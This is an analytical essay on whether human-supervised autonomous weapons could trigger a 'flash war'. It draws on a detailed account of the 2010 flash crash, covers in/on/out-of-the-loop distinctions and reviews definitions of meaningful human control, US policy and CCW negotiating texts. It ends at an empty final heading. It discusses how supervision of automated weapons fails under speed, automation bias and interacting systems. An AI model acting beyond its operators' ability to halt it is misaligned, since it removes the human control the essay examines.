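# Can a weapon under human supervision still start a flash war? What meaningful human control prevents and what it does not

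## What exactly is claimed about human-supervised weapons and flash wars?

A flash war is a hypothetical event in which interacting automated systems drive an exchange of force too fast for commanders to intervene. The term is modelled on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated traders helped push American share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes. Weapons that can select and attack a target without a person's approval already exist, and many of them are supervised by an operator who can switch them off. Some people think a supervised weapon could not start a flash war, because a person can always stop it. Others think supervision may only delay one.

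The disagreement matters for diplomacy because a growing number of states at United Nations talks in Geneva have backed an obligation to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning control that is substantive and not just nominal. That obligation would also guard against flash wars if supervision rules them out, but otherwise states could adopt it in full and still run the risk.

### Engagements and the three human roles

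An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. It comes near the end of a series of steps that militaries call the targeting cycle, or kill chain. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) lists these steps as finding a target, fixing it (establishing where it is), tracking it, selecting it for attack, engaging it, and assessing the effects. Machines already do some of the earlier work. A drone that flies itself from one satellite waypoint to the next does part of the finding. In 2019 General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented a simulated attack on a warship in which a satellite picked up the vessel, machines relayed the data to aircraft and command posts, and a destroyer was to fire a missile. Only that last step involved a human decision. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns selecting and engaging, because at those two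 steps a machine can take over the decision to use force.

The usual vocabulary places the person in, on or out of a "loop". The article *Autonomous Weapon Systems* likens this loop to the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the strategist John Boyd described, and credits a three-part version to Human Rights Watch. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives working definitions. (Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS, has written much of the literature on this subject.)

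A weapon with a human **in the loop** waits for a person's approval before each engagement. Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, works this way in its semi-autonomous mode. It tracks and classifies an incoming object, and an operator authorises the shot.

A weapon with a human **on the loop** engages targets on its own unless the person supervising it stops it. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against missiles, can fire without human input once the crew has activated it, and the crew can shut it off. The Patriot missile system also has an auto-fire mode, so a person's role depends on the mode a system is in. Scharre (2018) counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons of this kind.

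When a human is **out of the loop**, an activated weapon engages targets without anyone able to watch and halt it in time. The standard example is Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar, then attacks it. Scharre compares it with HARM, a missile that homes on the same kind of signal but which he classes as semi-autonomous. A person has chosen the particular radar HARM will attack, whereas with Harpy a person has chosen only an area and a type of target, and the munition selects the radar.

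The words "in time" matter because if a weapon fires faster than its supervisor can react, the supervisor is in effect out of the loop, even though the design places them on it. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where the passenger may have a steering wheel but the ability to grab it is "merely the illusion of control".

American policy draws the lines somewhat differently. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. Supervised weapons meet this definition even though an operator can override them. The directive describes supervised weapons as designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but whether operators manage this in combat is an empirical question. The directive's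 semi-autonomous category is also looser than "in the loop" as defined above. An operator may select a whole group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, so a single human decision can cover many engagements.

None of this vocabulary is settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The American definitions are due for revision, if the Pentagon has not already revised them. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

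NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of that report, shows why the supervised role matters. American targeting doctrine, as revised in April 2026, describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may also require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

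### Escalation, and where the phrase "flash war" comes from

Escalation is the growth of a conflict through more force, heavier weapons, new places or new parties. Governments often escalate on purpose, but the fear behind flash wars is of escalation they did not choose, which takes two forms.

*Accidental escalation* happens when a conflict grows through an act that nobody in authority intended. For example, an air defence battery might mistake a neighbouring country's airliner for a missile and shoot it down, and that country might retaliate. *Inadvertent escalation* happens when someone acts intentionally but does not foresee how the act will affect the adversary. For example, a commander might order a strike on an enemy radar without knowing that the enemy also relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack. Even if the strike goes as ordered, the enemy could take it for the start of a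 nuclear war.

Writers do not always distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. Sauer cites a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which players set their forces to "full auto" to signal resolve. In one case the automated systems responded to an unanticipated situation with force that the humans had not intended. RAND's report called this inadvertent escalation. By the definitions above it was accidental because nobody intended the use of force, although someone had deliberately switched to full auto and evidently failed to foresee the result.

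A supervisor is there to catch shots that nobody wanted. If the commander wanted the strike, the supervisor has no such error to catch, however the adversary interprets the strike.

The idea of a flash war is older than the phrase. Sauer credits the physicist Jürgen Altmann with first describing, in 2004, how very fast action and reaction would pressure two sides with autonomous weapons to attack quickly. The phrase was in print by April 2015, in Defense One's essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, though there may be earlier uses. Scharre titled Part IV of his book *Army of None* "Flash War", and CNAS (2018) summarised an article of his on the same danger. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described a flash war as interactions so fast that humans "really struggle to control" the escalation.

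The Defense One essay explained the mechanism with the example of two Amazon booksellers who used pricing programs for the same textbook on insect genetics in 2011. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other always set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a 100-dollar book would take about 52 rounds to reach 23 million dollars, and the actual listing passed 23.6 million. Both programs followed their rules correctly. The price rose because of how the two rules interacted, so someone checking only one program against its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

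Some writers use "flash war" without requiring that machines act faster than people can respond. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article with a fictional flash war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. In their story, the leaders of both countries authorise the exchange, and neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. By the definition at the start of this section, it counts as a flash war only if automated systems rushed the leaders into their decision.

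### The claim and the case against it

The 2015 Defense One essay also compared human control to the market's circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. American regulators updated them after the flash crash. The essay argued that a person in the loop is a "human circuit breaker" who can shut down an operation before it runs out of control. It conceded that people make mistakes, citing the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but argued that a person has the chance to keep a single tragedy from becoming a catastrophe.

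Sauer reaches a similar position by arguing that militaries lose "a versatile fail-safe mechanism" when they remove human control. Machines execute predefined actions, he says, whereas people can grasp an unusual situation, understand its context and reflect on the consequences of a decision.

Both rely on the same example, as does Scharre. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He correctly reported a malfunction. Satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. The incident is strong evidence that a person can recognise an error that a machine cannot, but weaker evidence about flash wars, because Petrov was watching a warning system rather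 than a weapon, he had minutes to decide, and no American system was reacting to the Soviet one while he decided.

These arguments do not establish that a supervised weapon *cannot* start a flash war, for two reasons. First, the Defense One essay praises having a person *in* the loop, whose inaction stops the weapon, whereas a supervised weapon has a person *on* the loop, who must act to stop it. Second, Sauer's argument, if it succeeds, shows that removing the person makes things more dangerous, which does not prove that keeping the person makes them safe. Scharre writes that a human in or on the loop will not necessarily prevent a failure and may notice it only after it has happened, though the person can limit the damage.

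We can investigate whether human supervision prevents a flash war only if supervision means something that can be checked beforehand, such as a trained operator with a display and a working means of stopping the weapon. If "human control" instead means that commanders can intervene in time, and a flash war means an exchange too fast for them to do so, then human control rules out a flash war by definition.

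In the 2025 essay *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton (an American infantry commander, a mathematician and a lecturer in military ethics) argue that human oversight may not be enough to prevent a flash war. AI systems on opposing sides could respond to each other in ways that people can neither predict nor control, or commanders short of time could defer to the machine's advice. Their example is a system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several defensive options. With minutes to respond and no practical way to verify the report, commanders might rely on the system entirely, and their judgement would become a formality.

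They write that human involvement "may only delay rather than prevent battlefield escalation" unless something can halt escalation on all sides of a conflict at once. Human intervention could also make matters worse, as they believe it did in 2010, when investors sold into the falling market. They compare the problem to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, escalation may be the best immediate move for a system built to maximise the chance of winning a battle. They reason from analogy rather than observed combat, so the "may" in their conclusion is appropriate.

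*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is harsher. It argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because decision windows are short, machines operate faster than people can think, and supervisors are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This objection concerns how well supervisors perform. Brown, Gould and Hamilton also raise the possibility that a conflict might grow even if supervisors perform well.

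The 2015 essay had already described that possibility, using the example of two countries whose cyber defences automatically hack back at an intruder. Country A breaks into B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure, A's defences respond in kind, and the volume of attacks crosses thresholds that extend the retaliation to new networks. Operators who noticed this early could stop their own side's attacks, but whichever country stopped first would be open to attack by the other, so neither has a good reason to go first. The "human circuit breaker" may therefore not act, even when the operators understand what is happening and are able to intervene.

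### Four parts to test

The claim that a supervised weapon cannot start a flash war therefore bundles together several statements:

1. No engagement starts without a human decision.
2. A supervisor can halt a wrong engagement in time.
3. A supervisor will recognise that an engagement is wrong.
4. Two supervised forces cannot drive each other upward.

Whether every engagement starts with a human decision depends on what counts as one. A ship's crew decides to activate Phalanx, but does not decide on each missile the gun then fires at. Militaries also pre-delegate, giving a machine or a subordinate advance authority to fire under stated conditions. A pre-delegated shot follows from a human decision, but the person may have made it hours earlier with a different situation in mind.

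Whether an operator can halt a wrong engagement in time can largely be calculated from how fast the weapon fires, how long a person needs to react, and how much delay the communications link adds. Whether the operator will recognize that the engagement is wrong is harder to quantify. It depends on what the display shows, on training, and on how much the operator has come to trust the system, so the evidence has to come from experiments and the record of real crews. Being able to stop the weapon within a second helps little if the operator takes a minute to see that anything is wrong.

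The statement about two forces is different because testing a single weapon and its crew can't settle it. It would be false if each side could approve or halt every shot correctly under its own rules and violence still rose with each exchange. As with the two booksellers, the fault would lie in how the two sets of rules interacted.

The answer may differ from part to part, and a failure in one part need not cause a war. A battery that nobody can stop in time might shoot down one friendly aircraft without starting a war. A warship might have an alert crew who can stop its gun at once, yet belong to a fleet that is being drawn into a war neither government wanted through a series of individually justified shots.

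## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and how far does the comparison with combat hold?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 lasted about 36 minutes, from 2:32 to 3:08 p.m. New York time. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and one contract was then worth about $55,000.

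### The sale, the fall and the pause

Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge against a further fall in shares it held. The trade magazine Financial Planning named the company as Waddell & Reed and reported that a trader had picked the selling program from a pull-down menu. The program sold at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed, and finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year the company had sold a position of similar size partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

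The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell many times a minute and try to hold very little at any moment. They soon held as much as they wanted. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts, then traded heavily with one another because few other buyers were left. The CFTC and SEC called this a "hot potato" effect and reported that, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

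The effect mattered because the fund company's program sold more whenever volume rose. A simple model shows how the program's sales and the reselling could feed each other. Suppose B contracts a minute change hands in other trading, and each contract the program sells is then resold k times. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (B + (1 + k)S) in the next. Its sales settle at about 0.10B a minute with no reselling, and at about 0.16B with four resales per contract. At just over ten resales, the multiplier 0.09 × (1 + k) passes 1 and sales grow every minute, like the prices of the two Amazon booksellers. These values of k are illustrative, not measured. But Kyle (2014), a finance professor who studied the trading records, also concluded in the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato volume sped up the sale.

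The E-mini lost more than 5 per cent from 2:41 to 2:45:27. By then, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, testified that the last 12.75 points of the fall took about half a second, as several participants sold a combined 1,100 contracts.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading under a preset rule called Stop Logic, which applied when a chain of waiting orders was about to move the price more than six points. For five seconds traders could enter, change and withdraw orders, but no trades could take place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does every day. The price steadied and then rose more than 40 points. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest, more than half its order, while the price was recovering.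 The order's size therefore can't fully explain the fall, which also depended on how many buyers there were.

Individual shares fared worse than the futures during that quarter of an hour. Some traders had been buying the falling futures and selling shares against them, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. Many shares kept dropping after the futures had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52. Orders went to other venues instead, and CME Group noted that 83 seconds later the share touched $39.37, down from around $60 earlier in the day. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had cost about $40, briefly traded at one cent.

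Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later agreed to cancel these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) is the closest study of how high-frequency traders behaved in the crash. It uses records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. It classes 16 accounts that traded a great deal while holding little as high-frequency traders. For each second, it compares the change in these traders' holdings with the price movement in that second and the 20 seconds before it, then tests whether the relationship changed while the market was collapsing.

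The relationship barely changed for the 16 high-frequency accounts. Only one of the terms tested differed significantly, and together they gave little sign of a change. The relationship did change for the slower firms in the same business. The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never went above about 4,000 contracts. While prices were falling, investors reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building positions bought. Kyle concluded in his slides that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

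High-frequency traders still made the crash worse. On ordinary days, they did about 34 per cent of the selling into other traders' offers to buy, but about 55 per cent of it just before the price dropped a step. They took the last offers at the old price before slower traders could withdraw them. They behaved similarly on 6 May, when the market was running out of offers to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2011 draft that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had worsened it. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version makes no causal claim, because holdings and prices affect each other and the method cannot separate the two effects.

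It is fair to say that high-frequency trading amplified the crash, but not that it caused it, although many people in finance believed it had. Kirilenko and colleagues, in a presentation of their early results, cited a June 2010 survey in which over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers blamed computers and high-frequency trading.

For weapons, it is more worrying if trading programs amplified the crash than if one rogue program caused it. An alert supervisor could have found a rogue program and switched it off. But a supervisor at one of these firms who was watching for odd behaviour would have seen a program trading much as it had on Monday.

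### What the people did

The trading firms had human supervisors. Many of their programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, leaving the next decision to people. Traders and risk managers had to judge whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, and whether they could afford more losses. They also had to guess whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, which could leave a firm with only one of two offsetting trades. The CFTC and SEC found that some firms then offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and that a significant number withdrew from the market completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only a few securities.

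Each of these decisions made sense for the firm that made it. Each was a kind of veto, and it served its purpose by stopping the firm's own program from doing the firm more damage. But every firm that withdrew also removed its offers to buy, and the shares fell further.

The official findings partly support Brown, Gould and Hamilton's point about investors who sold into the falling market. Many of the small investors' sales came from stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. An investor may have given that instruction weeks earlier with an ordinary bad day in mind. Stop-loss orders are the market's equivalent of pre-delegation, and on 6 May they took effect in circumstances that few of the investors had imagined.

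After 13 minutes of decline, the price of the E-mini turned at a preset five-second pause in trading, with no earlier veto by a supervisor. The pause may not have caused the recovery, since bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. It probably helped more by letting offers to buy build up while nobody could sell than by giving supervisors time to think, because five seconds is too short for a trading desk to discuss anything. Human decisions still mattered, because staff at the exchange had chosen the pause's threshold and length long before, in calmer conditions.

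### Circuit breakers before and after 2010

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, introduced after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered on 6 May because the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow's worst loss that afternoon was a little over 9 per cent. Under the rules of the time, even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

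In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause applied on every exchange at once, so orders could not move to another exchange as the Procter & Gamble orders had. *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by a panel of outside experts called the Joint Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues, then proposed going further. Since 2013 a rule called "limit up–limit down" has kept trades in each share within a band around its recent average price. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Regulators also changed the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day, and a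 fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next day.

Regulators still wanted firms to supervise their algorithms after the crash, but the CFTC recognized the limits of human supervision. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the panel wanted firms to show that they had evaluated how an algorithm would behave in various scenarios, and that the CFTC was considering specific duties to monitor automated trading. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading* (2013) also called for a re-evaluation of safeguards that "relied on human judgment and speeds".

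Preset halts have had mixed results since then. The 7 per cent threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and markets reopened in an orderly way each time. Halts worked less well on the morning of 24 August 2015. The E-mini fell to a preset limit of 5 per cent before the stock market opened, and paused from 9:25 to 9:30 (SEC 2015). The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 then opened 5.2 per cent down and was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35. Trading in individual shares and funds was halted nearly 1,300 times that day, and traders struggled to price a fund when they could not trade some of the shares inside it. The five-second pause of 2010 is therefore an encouraging but untypical example of a circuit breaker.

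### What carries over to combat

The comparison with combat holds most directly for speed. The last part of the E-mini's fall took half a second, and software that defends a ship or a computer network can also act within a fraction of a second. If two such systems responded to each other, they could go through several rounds of action and reaction before a person had understood the first.

Armed forces, like financial markets, can be what engineers call tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part reaches the others before anyone can isolate it. In 2010 the link between markets was a trade that firms normally make to keep prices in line, buying futures while selling shares. Military links include a shared radar picture, or a standing rule that an attack on one ship puts the whole fleet on alert. Distance and separate chains of command loosen these links in places, so how tightly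 coupled two armed forces are depends partly on how their governments have set them up.

Trading firms also hide their algorithms from each other, so nobody could have tested all these programs together before 6 May. Armed forces have stronger reasons for secrecy and less shared information. Everyone in the E-mini market could see recent trades and the orders waiting within ten price steps, though not who had placed them, while an air defence crew facing an unfamiliar drone has no comparable display that both sides can see.

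Rivals deceive each other as well. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in an American court to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. He had spoofed on the day of the crash, though how much this contributed to it is disputed. Spoofing is a crime in American markets, whereas misleading an enemy's sensors is a normal and mostly lawful part of war. Combat therefore looks more dangerous than the market did in terms of secrecy and deception.

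The last similarity is that many systems can fail at once. In the flash crash, many trading programs written by competing firms stopped at about the same time because they all had limits on how far prices could move. Copies of a weapon may all run the same software, so they could be even more likely to fail together. A tired operator might mistake one aircraft for a missile, but a bad software update could lead every battery in the country to make that mistake on the same morning. The more batteries that fire, the harder it is for the other side to believe it was an accident.

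### What does not carry over

Weapons run out, unlike the contracts traded in the flash crash. High-frequency traders could trade 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds because they were passing the same few around, and nothing was used up. A missile works once, and a launcher holds only a handful. This makes a runaway exchange of fire less likely, and limits any that starts to the weapons that are loaded and within range. Cyber attacks are a partial exception, since software can often repeat the same attack using almost no additional resources.

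Missiles also take time to fly. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour needs almost seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so two batteries that far apart, each waiting to be hit before it fired back, would manage about two shots between them in the 13 minutes the E-mini took to collapse. That delay helps the supervisor, but neither side has to wait for the impact. Radar may detect a launch within seconds, and a force that responds to launches can fire while the first missile is still in the air. So although flight time delays the destruction, it slows decisions only if both sides choose to wait. At short range, or in an exchange of jamming or cyber attacks, there is hardly any flight time to use.

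Another, less discussed difference is that trading programs trade all day, while most weapons spend most of their time switched off or with nothing to shoot at. On the days before the crash, about 99 E-mini contracts changed hands every second, so thousands of active programs would have been ready to respond to any large order. On an ordinary day, a false alarm in one weapon can trigger few others, which makes a flash war less likely than a flash crash. This protection shrinks in a crisis, when both sides have activated their defences and moved them closer together.

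These differences could support a good case that the comparison is misleading. The machines of 2010 also did not start the crash by themselves, since a person had set off a very large sale with a poorly chosen program, and prices recovered within the hour. I think this case works against the idea that the machines of two peaceful countries could suddenly go to war. It is weaker against the scenario that most worries Scharre, in which armed forces are already facing each other and an incident gives their machines something to respond to, as the fund company's order did for the trading programs in 2010.

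Switching off weapons also has a different effect from switching off trading programs. A market needs buyers, so firms that withdrew in 2010 deepened the fall. If every supervisor in a battle halted their weapons, the shooting would stop. Human intervention should therefore do more good in combat than it did on 6 May, provided that both sides intervene. A commander who halts alone may leave their own troops exposed, whereas traders who left the market early took no comparable risk.

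Markets also have their own check on a crash. When a sound company's shares sell for a fraction of their value, traders can profit by buying them, and such buyers helped prices recover within minutes in 2010. Combat has no equally dependable check, which makes a flash war harder to stop than a flash crash. A battery that has fired all its missiles is a more tempting target than before, so weakness can attract further attacks.

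War also has no authority that can halt both sides, as Scharre, who did much to popularise the comparison, points out himself. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble on its own floor, the share kept falling elsewhere because the other exchanges had not slowed with it. A government that halts its own weapons is in much the same position, except that its adversary is trying to harm it. Armed forces could in principle agree on preset halts, but they would have no regulator to impose them. A flash war would be worse than the crash because war has no ready equivalent of the trading halt, which seems to have helped most in the E-mini.

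Finally, deaths cannot be undone. After the crash, officials cancelled every trade at a price more than 60 per cent away from its pre-crash level, so the owner of a share sold for a cent got it back. This repaired much of the damage and removed much of the reason for anger. After a mistaken strike, a government can apologise and pay compensation, but the deaths can still become a reason for another strike, even if the automated exchange ended within minutes. Whether to act on that reason is a political decision, and leaders have often held back.

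## What does meaningful human control require?

Governments and scholars have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. Some definitions require a person to approve every shot. Others require only that a person can stop the weapon, or that people decide its targets, area and operating time before they switch it on. A warship's crew that leaves a defensive gun on automatic could meet one definition and violate another, so whether human control would prevent a flash war depends partly on which definition a government adopts.

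### Where the phrase came from

Histories of the debate usually credit the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British organisation. *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) responded to the British government's assurance that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what that control consisted of, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its papers of that year set three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

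*Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, which Article 36 prepared for a meeting of experts in Geneva in 2016, explains the word "meaningful". It starts from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Its key elements are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement and action, and accountability. It also includes "a potential for timely intervention", which was not among the three requirements of 2013.

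The 2016 paper also describes a problem with tying control to "an attack". A weapon might strike many targets over a wide area for several hours. If a military calls all of those strikes one attack, a single decision at the start covers them all, and the commander knows less and less about each one.

### Four accounts of control

Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a fairly permissive account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012. In their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Testing and training must also be good enough to give them effective control.

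Horowitz and Scharre argued that a sensible standard has to fit the way people already use weapons. Nobody can recall an unguided shell, so if control required the ability to intervene after firing, gunners would have lacked it for centuries. This is a good argument against requiring intervention in every case, but a gunner chooses where the shell will land, while an autonomous weapon may choose its target after the person's last decision.

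The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, asked for much more. In statements from 2014 onwards, it said that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, take an active part in every attack with time to deliberate, and have a means of aborting the attack quickly. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who chaired the committee, ranked human control on a five-level scale. Because of automation bias, he rejected the on-the-loop level, at which a person has only a short time to veto the machine's choice of target.

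Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, look less at what an operator does than at what the system responds to. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions, which they adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
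- **Tracing.** For any outcome, it must be possible to identify at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person at the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. A gun that holds fire whenever it detects a civilian aircraft's transponder does some tracking even with nobody watching it, while a gun whose operator approves each shot from a display that leaves out civilian aircraft does not. This account could also be easier than the others to extend to flash wars. Commanders usually have a strong reason not to start a war, and a weapon that keeps firing regardless of that reason is not tracking it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were writing about responsibility for harm, and nobody has an engineering test for whether a weapon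 tracks a government's wish to avoid war.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), divides measures for human control into three groups. Limits on the weapon cover its types of target, how long and over how wide an area it operates, and how it shuts down. Limits on the environment confine the weapon to areas away from civilians, or use warnings and barriers to keep civilians out. Measures on human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene.

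Armed forces are meant to combine these measures to suit the situation. A ship alone in mid-ocean could rely mainly on its empty surroundings, while the same ship in a busy strait would need closer supervision. This flexibility makes the scheme usable but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a particular force has done enough.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" or set a fixed level of judgement. In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. It added that commanders can exercise this judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how,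 when, where and why to use it.

The directive does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographical area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. The 2012 version mentioned only the time frame, and the 2023 version added the area.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most new ones before development starts and again before troops receive them. It exempts supervised weapons that defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target objects and not people. In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. Such weapons mostly shoot at incoming missiles and drones, and a crew without one might be killed, so there is a case for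 leniency. But the exemption depends partly on supervision, and it covers attacks that leave a supervisor the least time to act.

The directive requires testing to show that weapons work in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and it counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. But it uses "failure" to mean that a weapon does not perform as intended, so a weapon that performs as intended and thereby triggers an opposing weapon has not failed in this sense.

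The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline for the Pentagon to update its policy. That deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive.

### The Geneva text of December 2025

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on the "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The governments left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

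The Chair's drafts used the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of meaningful human control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by the disarmament monitoring organisation Reaching Critical Will, records that the Chair asked governments whether the new term would allow people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. In their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), several governments saw "growing convergence" around the term.

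The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) implies that the answer to the Chair's question is yes. It characterises LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, and it allows their use under certain conditions. Requiring a person to approve each engagement would contradict that characterisation and amount to a ban.

The central provision makes context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, and in particular with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. States should ensure such control through measures that include the following:

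- People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
- The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
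- People can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The "and/or" in the fourth measure makes supervision one way to satisfy the text, but not a requirement. A munition that nobody can call back could still comply if it destroys itself when its time runs out.

Other provisions deal with the quality of control. States should test the weapons in realistic simulations, take steps against automation bias, and provide understandable interfaces and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". Most of these measures are worded with "should" rather than "must". The group had agreed to the text only provisionally, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

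### What the experts adopted in September 2026

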